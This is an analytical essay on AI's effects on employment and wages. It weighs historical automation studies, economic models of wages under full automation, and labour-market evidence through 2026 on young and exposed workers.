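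The Swedish losses are smaller partly because the average includes people who never lost their jobs. If one worker in ten loses 25 percent of their earnings and the other nine lose nothing, the average loss is 2.5 percent. Occupations also tend to shrink gradually, which gives people time to retire or move to other work. An optimist citing the Swedish average and a pessimist citing the Pennsylvania losses could therefore both be describing the same labour market.

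Age doesn't have a consistent effect. An earlier version of *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) summarises research that found larger losses among younger and less skilled workers in declining occupations. But among telephone operators, older women were more likely to stop working.

### The claim that most jobs are new

Optimists often say that about 60 percent of Americans work in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The figure comes from *New Frontiers* (2024) by Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller. The Census Bureau keeps an index of job titles, which its staff use to sort people's answers on census forms into occupations. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the index and counted the added titles as new, except those that only reworded old ones. They then estimated the share of 2018 employment in titles added since 1940.

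A job title is much narrower than an occupation. Wind turbine technicians do work that nobody did in 1940, but the list also includes sommeliers, and people served wine for a living long before the index included that title. Many new titles are specialised versions of old ones. Feigenbaum and Gross give the example of the medical stenographer, a stenographer who took notes for doctors. Tawil therefore overstates the finding by writing that 60 percent of jobs were in "professions that did not exist in 1940".

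The figure also can't show whether new work made up for the jobs lost to machines. Suppose an economy has 100 jobs, loses 70 of them and gains 45 new ones. It now has 75 jobs, 60 percent of them new, but employment has fallen by a quarter. American employment did grow enormously after 1940, but we know that from the total number of jobs, not from the share with new titles.

It also doesn't show that displaced people got the new jobs. Someone who was 20 in 1940 was 98 in 2018, so the two groups of workers hardly overlap. a16z makes the same unsupported inference over a shorter period, pointing out that in 2000 it was easy to imagine travel agents losing their jobs but hard to imagine an industry built around moving companies' computing to the cloud. The essay gives no evidence that any travel agents moved into that industry.

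The other findings in *New Frontiers* are less comforting than its best-known number. Until 1980, new job titles appeared mostly in middle-paid factory and office work. Since then, they have appeared mostly in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. A displaced clerk would need years of training for many of the professional jobs and would often take a pay cut in the service jobs.

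Autor and colleagues also used the text of patents to separate inventions that automate an occupation's tasks from those that add to what its workers can produce. Demand for labour fell in occupations exposed to the first kind and rose in those exposed to the second. Since about 1980, automation has reduced demand more strongly than before, but the other inventions have not raised it more strongly. New work has kept appearing, but this change is a reason to doubt that it will always make up for the work lost to automation.

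### Choosing cases before knowing how they ended

The strength of an argument from examples depends on how the author chose them. Suppose that machines transformed 20 occupations, of which 8 grew and 12 shrank. If four of the 20 were drawn at random, the chance that all four had grown would be about 1.4 percent. But an author who is free to choose can always find four examples to support either optimism or pessimism, and readers who see only those four can't tell what happened to the other 16.

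In an essay for Andreessen Horowitz, David George admits that farming and travel agencies shed workers, but in each of his cases he treats the growth of other American jobs as the good outcome. American employment grew over the whole century, so almost any invention would look successful by that standard. On the question of total employment, his examples are largely the same success counted several times. A pessimist who lists hand spinners, handloom weavers and horses has also picked cases by their outcome.

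A fairer method is to set the rules before looking at the results:

1. **Choose the cases by something other than their outcome.** For example, take every occupation with at least 100,000 workers in the 1950 census for which a machine that could do the main task was on sale by 1980.
2. **Fix the period.** Follow each occupation for 30 years after the machine went on sale, and report the result every ten years so that a reversal like the tellers' is visible.
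3. **Fix the measures.** Record the number of jobs, their pay, what happened to the existing workers and what happened to young people who would have joined them.
4. **Report every case,** including those where the records are missing.

Few people arguing about AI could do all this themselves, but they can favour studies that come close. Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of robots covers areas that prospered and areas that declined. Feigenbaum and Gross chose telephone operators because the job was common and machines replaced it abruptly. Those are good reasons, and they don't depend on how the women fared.

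Bessen also offers a better test than his account of tellers. He looked at five major groups of occupations over about three decades and found that only manufacturing had lost jobs overall, about 5 million, while growth elsewhere more than made up for the loss. This is evidence that computers had not reduced total employment by the time he wrote. We can learn little from it about individual workers, because the total stays the same when a typographer loses a job and a graphic designer finds one.

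In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), Bessen concluded that, of about 270 occupations in the 1950 census, automation had eliminated only one, elevator operators. Working from a complete list was sound, but the result can mislead because an occupation counts as surviving as long as anyone still does it. Telephone operators and bank tellers therefore both count as survivors, regardless of how many people still do each job.

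## When economic theory predicts work for people, and at what wage

Bessen's list shows that past machines rarely eliminated an occupation, but the claim that people will *always* have work needs a reason that would still apply to much more capable machines. In his talk *The economics of transformative AI*, Anton Korinek says that no economic law requires technology to create jobs, and that it has done so only because human labour was the scarce input. Optimists reply that automation raises demand for the tasks it leaves to people, that cheaper products sell in larger numbers, and that people will keep a comparative advantage in something. These arguments hold only under certain conditions, and some of them imply that people will have jobs but not that those jobs will pay a living wage.

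### How cheap a machine must be to raise demand for labour

Acemoglu and Restrepo order the tasks of production from those best suited to machines to those best suited to people. Automation extends the range of tasks that machines do, while new tasks are added at the people's end. In this model, new tasks always increase the demand for labour because they raise both output and the labour share, but automation increases it only if the machines save enough money.

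The simplest version of the model gives an exact condition. In it, the labour share equals the share of tasks that people do, and the supplies of labour and machinery are fixed. Automating a few more tasks then raises the wage bill only if:

ln(cost with a worker / cost with a machine) > 1 / labour share

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose people do 60 percent of the tasks, and machines take over one percentage point of them:

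| Machine's cost for a task that costs $100 with a worker | Output | Labour share | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | +0.7% | 60% → 59% | −1.0% |
| $10 | +2.3% | 60% → 59% | +0.6% |

The break-even point is about $19, so a machine that only halves the cost reduces the demand for labour. If people did only 30 percent of the tasks, the break-even point would be below $4, because losing the same number of tasks would take away a larger share of their work. The more an economy has already automated, the harder it is for further automation to help workers. The calculation leaves out later investment in machinery, which can raise wages again.

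Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimated how these effects changed the American wage bill per person:

| Average effect per year | 1947–87 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| New tasks | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Total change, including smaller effects | +2.5% | +1.33% |

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that new tasks almost exactly made up for displacement for four decades, and then stopped doing so. Their estimates are indirect. When an industry's labour share fell by more than wages and the cost of capital could explain, they counted the difference as displacement, and when it rose by more, they counted the difference as new tasks. A loss of bargaining power among workers could therefore be mistaken for automation. Still, nothing in the model guarantees that new tasks will appear quickly enough.

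New jobs will not necessarily go to people. Korinek and Suh point out in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Writing instructions for an AI system, for example, involves deciding what one wants, reading the result and judging it. A machine that already had those abilities could do the new job as soon as the job appeared.

### Cheaper products and Jevons's paradox

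In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because people found many new uses for cheaper power. Technology executives now make the same argument about work. Noahpinion quotes Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, who expects businesses to use code in far more of their operations as it gets cheaper, creating work in areas such as security and law.

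Whether that happens in a given trade depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Suppose workers become twice as productive and the price halves. Sales are then 2^*e* times as high, and each sale needs half as much labour:

labour needed = 2^*e* / 2 = 2^(*e* − 1)

The trade needs 41 percent more labour if *e* is 1.5, the same amount if *e* is 1, and 29 percent less if *e* is 0.5.

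Even an elasticity of 1.5 may not be enough, because prices rarely fall in proportion to productivity gains. If wages make up 60 percent of a firm's costs, doubling productivity reduces total costs by only 30 percent. If the price falls by the same 30 percent, sales rise by 71 percent and the labour needed falls by 15 percent. The elasticity would have to be above 1.9 for the trade to add jobs.

Elasticity also varies between products and changes over time. Clients asked accountants many more questions once the answers were cheap, but few people would want a second tax return. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Phil Trammell gives computing as an example of demand failing to keep up with supply. The number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold, but the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen.

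An appeal to Jevons's paradox therefore needs evidence about the particular product. It also assumes that people still do part of the work, just as the better steam engines still burned coal. Susskind's driverless car needs no driver, however many journeys people make. We also can't infer much about total employment from the paradox, because customers who spend more on software have less to spend on other things. Levie expects AI to create demand for a skill far more often than it eliminates the work. He may be right, but Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, told Patel that economists lack the data on elasticities needed to check such claims.

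### Comparative advantage and the ceiling on pay

Comparative advantage is the argument that seems to justify "always", because it applies even to machines that are better than people at everything. Suppose a person can write one report or make one care visit in an hour, and an AI unit (a computer with a robot body) can do far more of either:

| | Reports per hour | Visits per hour | Reports given up for each visit |
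|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI unit | 100 | 10 | 10 |

The AI unit is better at both visits and reports, but it gives up ten reports for each visit it makes, while the person gives up only one. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in visits. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* argues that comparative advantage will keep people in work because people are short of time while AI is short of computing power, so they will give up different amounts of other work to do the same task.

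In this example, the AI's cost also limits the person's pay. If an AI unit costs $200 an hour, it can make a visit for $20, so nobody has a reason to pay a person more than that. If the unit costs $2 an hour, the limit is $0.20. The person has the same comparative advantage in both cases, but would be unemployed in the second because American employers can't legally pay less than the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.

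Such a fall in cost could happen quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023. At that rate, $200 would become $2 in less than two years. But the estimate comes from tests in mathematics, science and games of skill, and a robot that visits patients might become cheaper much more slowly.

The limit on the person's pay depends on two assumptions: that customers consider the AI's visits just as good, and that companies can build more AI units whenever it is profitable. Suppose instead that the number of units is fixed and a report sells for $5. An hour of AI time is then worth $500 in reports, however little the unit cost to build. Its owner would want at least $50 for a visit, so the person could charge up to $50. On Noahpinion, Noah Smith defends comparative advantage by arguing that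 making AI cheaper doesn't lower its opportunity cost as long as something limits its supply. That is correct, but a company that can build a unit for $2 an hour and rent it out for $500 will build more. Reports then become plentiful, their price falls, and the limit on the person's pay falls too. In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith says he meant only that such jobs were possible.

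A low money wage doesn't always mean poverty. At $20 an hour the person can buy one visit or ten reports from an AI unit, and at $0.20 they can still buy the same because AI's prices have fallen as well. But they can afford much less of anything that AI can't make cheaper. A rent of $1,500 a month takes 75 hours of work at $20 an hour and 7,500 hours at $0.20, about ten times the number of hours in a month.

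### Whether wages could fall below subsistence

This is the basis of the argument by Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. Matthew Barnett starts from a standard equation for an economy's output:

output = technology × labour^*a* × capital^*b* × land^*c*

In a Cobb-Douglas model whose exponents add up to 1, doubling every input doubles output. In a competitive market, workers earn what one more worker would add to output. An AI that can do any job counts as extra labour, so if the number of AI workers grows but the amount of land doesn't, each additional worker adds less and everyone's wage falls.

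Barnett gives no values for the exponents, so this example uses 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. If labour and capital both increase a thousandfold and technology stays the same, wages halve. For wages to fall by 95 percent, labour and capital would both have to grow about ten-trillion-fold. If AI workers multiplied while all other capital stayed fixed, a roughly 1,800-fold increase in labour would be enough. Barnett thinks something like this could happen in the short term, because the world's computing power doubles every few years while a railway network takes decades to expand. But other capital would not stay fixed, since AI workers could help build it.

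Better technology would push wages up, and Barnett expects this for a while to outweigh the forces pushing them down. He argues that it can't do so forever, because productivity growth of only 1 percent a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, scarce land and energy would determine wages. Without AI, wages below subsistence would eventually reduce the number of workers, which would push pay back up. But AI workers need only enough energy to run, so their numbers could keep growing even after wages fell too low for people to live on.

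Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are guesses that don't come from the equation. The long-run argument also depends on how easily other inputs can replace the scarce one. If farmland has no good substitute, wages measured in food could fall much faster than in the example.

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technological progress, answered that a theory that predicts mass starvation alongside the most advanced technology ever built must have gone wrong. Barnett, however, expects people to live on investments, welfare and charity rather than starve. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that most people would be much better off even as wages collapsed. They run a company, Mechanize, that aims to automate all work, so they have an interest in making that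 future look attractive. Their argument also depends on people without investments receiving money from those who have them.

Crawford's better objection is that AI is a tool, so the equation should count it as capital, and more capital raises wages. He expects people to move up to managing AI workers, then to running businesses staffed by them, and finally to setting goals for the whole economy, as a board of directors does for a company. This is plausible while AI needs managers. But Crawford expects most people in a fully automated economy to stop working for a living, so he is defending prosperity more than employment. He also accepts that comparative advantage doesn't determine what people earn.

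Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, makes the stronger claim that AGI won't make human labour worthless. He points out that the labour share has stayed at 50 to 60 percent for about 200 years despite constant automation. Over the same period, the incomes of less skilled workers rose even as population growth and better transport brought them into competition with many millions of more able people.

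Neither point settles the matter. On Acemoglu and Restrepo's figures, the labour share was stable after the war because new tasks happened to offset the work lost to automation, and it may not stay stable if they stop doing so. And able people were never easy to copy. Each took about 20 years to raise, earned a wage and spent part of it on other people's work. None of this has to be true of an AI worker. In a later essay, Tabarrok accepts that nothing guarantees higher wages.

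### Two models of full automation

Korinek and Suh treat AI as capital, as Crawford wants, and still find that wages can collapse. They rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. As computing gets cheaper, machines take over harder tasks and people concentrate on those that remain. Because production needs all the tasks, people's work is valuable as long as it is the scarcest part. It stops being scarce when the share of tasks that machines can do reaches:

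capital / (capital + labour)

With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, that point is 10/11, or about 91 percent. In one example with these numbers, wages climb steeply until machines can do a little over 80 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent. A worker in that economy would see pay rise faster and faster until shortly before it fell, so rising wages are weak evidence that work will last.

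Korinek and Suh also simulated four possible futures:

| Scenario | Tasks that machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| AGI within 20 years | All | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI within 5 years | All | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many at once, but a hard remainder is left | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

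A collapse doesn't mean a wage of zero. With the paper's settings, pay falls to a little over a third of its starting level.

The forecast therefore depends mainly on whether there will always be some tasks that machines can't do. Korinek and Suh note that the brain's computing power is finite, which suggests that no human task is infinitely hard. But even an endless supply of tasks for humans isn't enough to keep wages rising if production also needs a fixed resource. When they added one that receives 10 percent of income, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peaked after about ten years, and labour was no longer scarce after 25. Automated research has the opposite effect and can make wages grow again after a collapse. No version of the model includes both, so it can't show which effect would be stronger.

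Restrepo is more optimistic about pay, although labour's share of income falls to zero. He argues that AI would eventually do every task that growth depends on. If only people did some of those tasks, their output would stay fixed while AI's kept expanding, and growth would stall. This is consistent with comparative advantage, because a very large country trading with a small one may produce both goods and set their prices.

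In Restrepo's model, total wages are at least as high as before AGI, because a group of workers could always withdraw into a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This proof assumes that skill and computing power are the only scarce resources. Real workers would also need land, energy and machinery, and would have to outbid the owners of AI for them. Restrepo acknowledges this, though he expects AI to make such resources more plentiful. In Korinek and Suh's model, by contrast, full automation leaves workers with the wage they would earn with no machines at all. That is far below today's wage, because today's workers benefit from machines that can't replace them. Restrepo's model starts from an economy without computing power, so its workers have no such advantage to lose.

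The average wage would hide some workers' large losses in any case. If computing power is the bottleneck, Restrepo expects people to move gradually out of automated tasks. If computing power is plentiful and software breakthroughs are the bottleneck, each breakthrough could cut some workers' pay overnight.

### Paying for human contact

The arguments so far assume that customers don't care who does the work. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, argues that they often do, and that a "relational sector" of workers such as teachers, nurses, therapists and performers will grow as machines make everything else cheap. He cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute more than three-quarters of past shifts between industries to changes in what people wanted as they got richer. In 2022 the top fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much overall as the bottom fifth, and the ratio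 was larger for restaurants, entertainment and education.

Imas and Graelin Mandel also had people bid for art prints. When told that a print was the only copy, people bid 44 percent more for it if a person had made it and 21 percent more if AI was involved. This supports the idea that buyers see AI's work as easy to reproduce. But people buy art partly because it is rare, so the result is weaker evidence about nursing, where patients may care more about getting well.

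Trammell doubts that getting richer is enough to shift people's spending toward human work. People are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages, he writes in reply to Imas, yet they spend almost none of their income on human performers, because inventors kept giving them other things to buy. Mongolians of the distant past who assumed that the range of goods would never change might have predicted that their rich descendants would tire of yurts and yogurt and spend everything on singers. He does accept, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, that some goods need people by definition, such as a concert by human musicians.

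Smith has seen people pay extra for a driverless Waymo taxi to avoid a human driver, and he suspects that children who grow up with AI tutors will care less about human contact. Restrepo asks whether parents would really keep a sick child from a superhuman AI doctor because it wasn't human.

Imas himself thinks labour's share of income may well shrink, though not to zero, and a smaller share can still mean more money. If total income grew tenfold while the share spent on human contact fell from 20 to 5 percent, that spending would be two and a half times as high. But pay would also depend on how many people wanted those jobs. If most office workers tried to become carers or fitness instructors, they could drive down pay, as new handloom weavers did.

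### Scarce computing power and the law

A shortage of computing power would also protect workers, because owners would save what they had for the most valuable tasks. So far, demand for computing power has grown faster than supply. Patel notes that renting an H100, a popular Nvidia chip, costs more than it did three years ago, although much better chips are now available.

Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million of the most advanced AI agents at once. An agent that runs day and night works about four times the hours of a full-time employee, so this equals roughly 140 million to 720 million workers, before allowing for AI's greater speed. The world has more than 3 billion workers. If every job needed the best models, there would not be enough computing power to replace most people for some years. But Epoch AI also estimates that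 the same memory could run billions of agents based on efficient open models, so the shortage would protect workers much less in jobs those models can do. Companies also build more chips when rental prices are high.

Governments could reserve some work for people however cheap AI became. Korinek and Suh suggest that society might keep priests, judges and lawmakers human. They also calculate the effect of slowing automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. In their 20-year AGI scenario, the government would not need to act until year 14, and wages would then keep rising instead of collapsing. The country would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost all of the output it could have had. Voters might find that hard to accept, especially if a neighbouring country had chosen differently. It would be cheaper to let machines do the work and share out the income,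 so protecting jobs makes most sense for people who value work for its own sake.

### Are people like horses?

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief warned that people would become less important in production, as horses had when tractors arrived. The comparison shows why comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living. Horses presumably still had a comparative advantage in something, but farmers stopped keeping them once their work was worth less than their feed and stabling.

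People differ from horses in ways that matter, though several of the differences protect their income and not their jobs:

- People can own machines. An owner can live well without a job, but the richest tenth of American households hold most of the country's wealth, so other people would get little this way unless ownership spread.
- People can vote. They can demand a share of the income from AI or laws that reserve jobs for humans, provided that governments still answer to them.
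- People buy things. This creates jobs for other people only if the buyers have money and choose human work over a machine's.
- People can learn new trades and use new tools, as Tabarrok stresses. A tractor made farmers more productive and did nothing for the horse. This has been the main protection until now, and it lasts only while machines can't learn the new trades as well.

Imas adds that customers never cared whether a horse pulled the plough, but may care whether a person teaches their child. He says his argument fails if there are too few jobs where customers care whether a person does the work.

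The table combines these conditions. "Good pay" means that wages buy at least as much as they do today.

| Outcome | When theory predicts it |
|---|---|
| Jobs and good pay | Production still needs tasks that only people can do, and investment keeps up with automation. Or machines can do everything, but customers or laws insist on people for enough of the work and have the income to pay for it. |
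| Jobs without good pay | Machines can do everything equally well and companies can easily build more of them, while land, energy or another necessity stays scarce. People may legally work for whatever they can get. |
| Good pay without many jobs | Only a few people have skills that machines lack, or a high minimum wage prevents the rest from competing with machines on price. |
| Neither | Machines can do everything, neither customers nor laws favour people, and a person's work is worth less than the cost of hiring and supervising them. |

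## What the employment data on AI show through 2026

Only employment records can show whether people have already lost jobs to AI, but those records are hard to interpret. American employers added just 29,000 jobs in September 2026, yet unemployment was only 4.2 percent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). Pessimists can cite the weak job growth and optimists the low unemployment, but neither figure measures the effect of AI, because nobody knows what it would have been without AI. Researchers therefore compare occupations that AI could affect a lot with those it could affect only a little.

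### Exposure scores and difference-in-differences

Researchers use AI exposure scores to sort occupations. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2024) presents one of the best-known scores. For each task on a US list of occupational tasks, people and the language model GPT-4 judged whether such a model could halve the time the task takes without making the result worse. A task counts in full if the model could do this alone, and as half a task if it would need extra software. If the model could do this alone for 6 of an occupation's 20 tasks, and with extra software for another 8, the occupation's score is (6 + 0.5 × 8) / 20 = 0.5. Anthropic's Economic Index instead measures how often people use the company's model, Claude, for an occupation's tasks.

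The advocacy group TechEquity objects in *AI & Jobs* that such scores treat a job as a list of separate tasks, often rely on an AI model's opinion of what AI can do, and assume that employers will replace anyone whose tasks AI can do. These objections matter less when researchers use the score only to group occupations and then look at what happened to employment. But a poor score can still hide a real effect. Suppose AI raises unemployment by 5 percentage points in exposed occupations and not at all elsewhere, but the score misclassifies a fifth of each group. The measured gap would be only 3 points.

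Once researchers have the two groups, they usually calculate a difference-in-differences:

effect = change in exposed occupations − change in less exposed occupations

If unemployment rises from 3 to 4 percent in exposed occupations and from 5 to 5.6 percent in the others, the estimated effect is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 percentage points. The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general slowdown.

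The comparison is fair only if employment in both groups would have changed by the same percentage without AI. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the groups followed similar trends before AI arrived. AI must also have no effect on employment in the less exposed group. Suppose each group has 100 young workers, and AI causes 10 people who would have become programmers or clerks to take less exposed jobs instead. Employment then falls 10% in the more exposed group and rises 10% in the other, a gap of 20 percentage points, though all 200 people still have work.

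### What else could have caused the gap

The timing of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 makes it hard to isolate AI's effect on employment. The Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates that March, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic were about to cut back. Either change could have hurt programmers more than nurses or cooks.

Ageing can also change employment in ways that look like effects of AI. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) reports that people in the most exposed occupations tend to be older than other workers, so more of them may be about to retire. Among the young, an age group can shrink when hiring slows, because its oldest members keep leaving it. Suppose a bank employs 400 graduates aged 22 to 25. Each year 100 of them turn 26 and the bank hires 100 new 22-year-olds. If high interest rates lead it to halve its hiring for two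 years, it will have 300 left, a fall of 25 percent, without dismissing anyone. If a supermarket that recruits at 18 also halved its hiring, its number of workers aged 22 to 25 would not fall for four years, because people it had already hired would keep turning 22. Bank work is more exposed to AI than shelf-stacking, so a researcher could mistake this difference in employment for an effect of AI.

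The timing is another reason for doubt. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) found in monthly unemployment insurance records that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Something other than ChatGPT must have started that rise, although AI could have added to it later. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2025) found that exposure scores, taken together, predicted unemployment risk even in data for 2010 to 2020. Exposed occupations can evidently do worse than others for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

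### Longer searches for work

*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a Cleveland Fed commentary (Kaymak, November 2026), reported that unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among young workers. People in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not losing or leaving jobs any faster.

Unemployment can rise in this way without any extra layoffs, so layoff counts would miss it. If 1 percent of workers lose their jobs each month and 25 percent of the unemployed find one, the unemployment rate settles at 1 / (1 + 25), or about 3.8 percent. If only 20 percent of the unemployed find one, it settles at about 4.8 percent.

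Borovičková and Macaluso, two economists at the Richmond Fed, studied how much of the national slowdown AI could explain. *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (2026) found larger declines in job finding in highly exposed occupations. *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026) divided the decline between July 2023 and March 2026 among groups of workers. The rate at which people left unemployment fell most for those with steady work histories in exposed occupations, but this group was too small to account for more than about a third of the total decline. Workers in less exposed occupations accounted for roughly half.

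Borovičková and Macaluso conclude that AI is driving the gap between more and less exposed workers with steady work histories, but their evidence doesn't establish this. A similar gap opened briefly in the early 2000s. They attribute it to the spread of personal computers, but the dot-com bust happened at the same time and could also have caused it. The slump in technology hiring after the pandemic could likewise have caused the current gap.

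Other estimates of AI's effect on national unemployment are small. Morgan Stanley put it at 0.15 percentage points in August 2026, according to Allwork.Space's *AI Is Starting To Push Young Workers Out Of The Job Market* (2026). In a labour force of about 170 million, that is roughly 250,000 people. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) attributes the largest share of young workers' difficulties between April 2023 and December 2025 to the fall in job openings, and a smaller but meaningful share to demand for AI-related jobs. These shares are hard to interpret because AI may be one reason employers advertise fewer openings.

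#### The graduates of 2026

If AI was making it harder to get a first office job, people who left university in 2026 should have been among the first affected. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect in the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer in education. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers.

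They found no spike in unemployment among young graduates, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate, but there was still no significant rise in 2026. When they compared occupations, they found some sign that unemployment in 2026 was linked to whether the work could be done remotely.

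Another September paper seems to contradict them. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates from the most exposed subjects and their earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. Both results could be right. If those subjects produced a fifth of all graduates, a 5-point fall among them would lower employment for graduates as a whole by only 1 point. Also, a computer science graduate working in a shop doesn't raise the unemployment rate, and one who stays on for a master's degree isn't in Fairlie and Wu's sample.

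#### The mix of occupations

The Budget Lab at Yale University measures how far the mix of occupations across the whole workforce has shifted since ChatGPT appeared (Brookings, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*). The lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix was changing somewhat faster than in the past, but that the faster change had begun before AI was widespread. The lab's update of 14 October 2026 still found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

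This method is good at detecting the collapse of a large occupation. It would miss a firm that hired senior programmers instead of the same number of junior ones, because the total number of programmers would stay the same. In Fortune's *The Gen Z hiring nightmare is real* (2025), Martha Gimbel, who worked on the Yale study, described AI's effects as "very specific impacts in very targeted populations". She thought a general slowdown was the likelier problem for most young job seekers.

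### Missing hires and postponed layoffs

If employers respond to AI by not hiring, the people who lose out are those who would have been hired. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two research and policy groups, tried to count these lost jobs in a report covered by Axios (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). They estimated that if white-collar employment had kept growing as it did between 2005 and 2019, there would now be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. The actual number is about 31.9 million, or 1.5 million fewer.

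That number depends heavily on the trend line. If an ageing population had reduced normal growth by 0.3 percentage points a year since 2019, the expected total would be about 700,000 lower, and the shortfall would shrink by almost half. The report's other count, which doesn't use a trend line, shows that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. But April 2023 came soon after the pandemic hiring boom, and the researchers say the end of that boom and higher interest rates may explain part of the gap.

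Goldman Sachs expects most of the job losses from AI to come later. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports an October estimate by the bank's economist Joseph Briggs that AI could displace up to 9 percent of workers and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3 percent. In August 2025, Briggs and a colleague had put the displaced share at 6 to 7 percent. Both estimates assume that AI eventually raises productivity by 15 percent.

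Displaced workers may find new jobs quickly, so the timing of job losses matters more than the total. If 9 percent of workers lost their jobs evenly over ten years and each took six months to find another, about 0.45 percent of workers would be unemployed because of AI at any time. If the losses came evenly over two years, the figure would be 2.25 percent, and workers would probably need longer than six months because so many others would be looking.

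Briggs thinks the losses will be concentrated in recessions because past losses were. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerical work and machine operation, was stable while the economy grew, then dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not return to its earlier level. In 25 occupations that technology had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. Most occupations lose jobs in a recession, so the lasting decline in routine jobs is better evidence for Briggs's view.

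If Briggs is right, steady employment figures in a growing economy are weak evidence that AI is harmless. But someone whose forecast of job losses failed could also excuse it by saying the losses will come in the next recession. The fair test will be whether occupations exposed to AI lose more jobs than others in that recession, and whether those jobs return.

### The Stanford study of young workers

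The most discussed evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the latest version of a Stanford University study first published in August 2025. It uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at firms that stayed in the data throughout.

The data show no widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced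 workers showed no comparable gap.

The 19 percent gap mainly reflects reduced hiring, as young workers in exposed occupations did not leave their jobs any faster than before. Employment in the whole age group fell by only 1.9 percent, so the gap does not mean that 19 percent of young workers lost their jobs. By the simpler measure that the researchers now use, the gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. The 13 percent that *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* originally reported isn't comparable with these figures because it was adjusted for changes at each firm.

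#### How well it survives other explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also estimated how much worse young workers did in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, and then adjusted for other differences between occupations:

| Adjusted for | Employment gap, ages 22–25 | 95 percent margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | ±7.1 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | ±8.0 |
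| Working from home | −15.2 points | ±9.0 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points | ±10.4 |
| All three | −8.0 points | ±11.2 |

Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) had argued in an earlier reply to critics, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, that rates affect employment in general but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. The adjustment is imperfect because it relies on how occupations responded to rates before 2020, mainly in goods-producing industries, and programmers may have been more sensitive to the 2022 rate increases.

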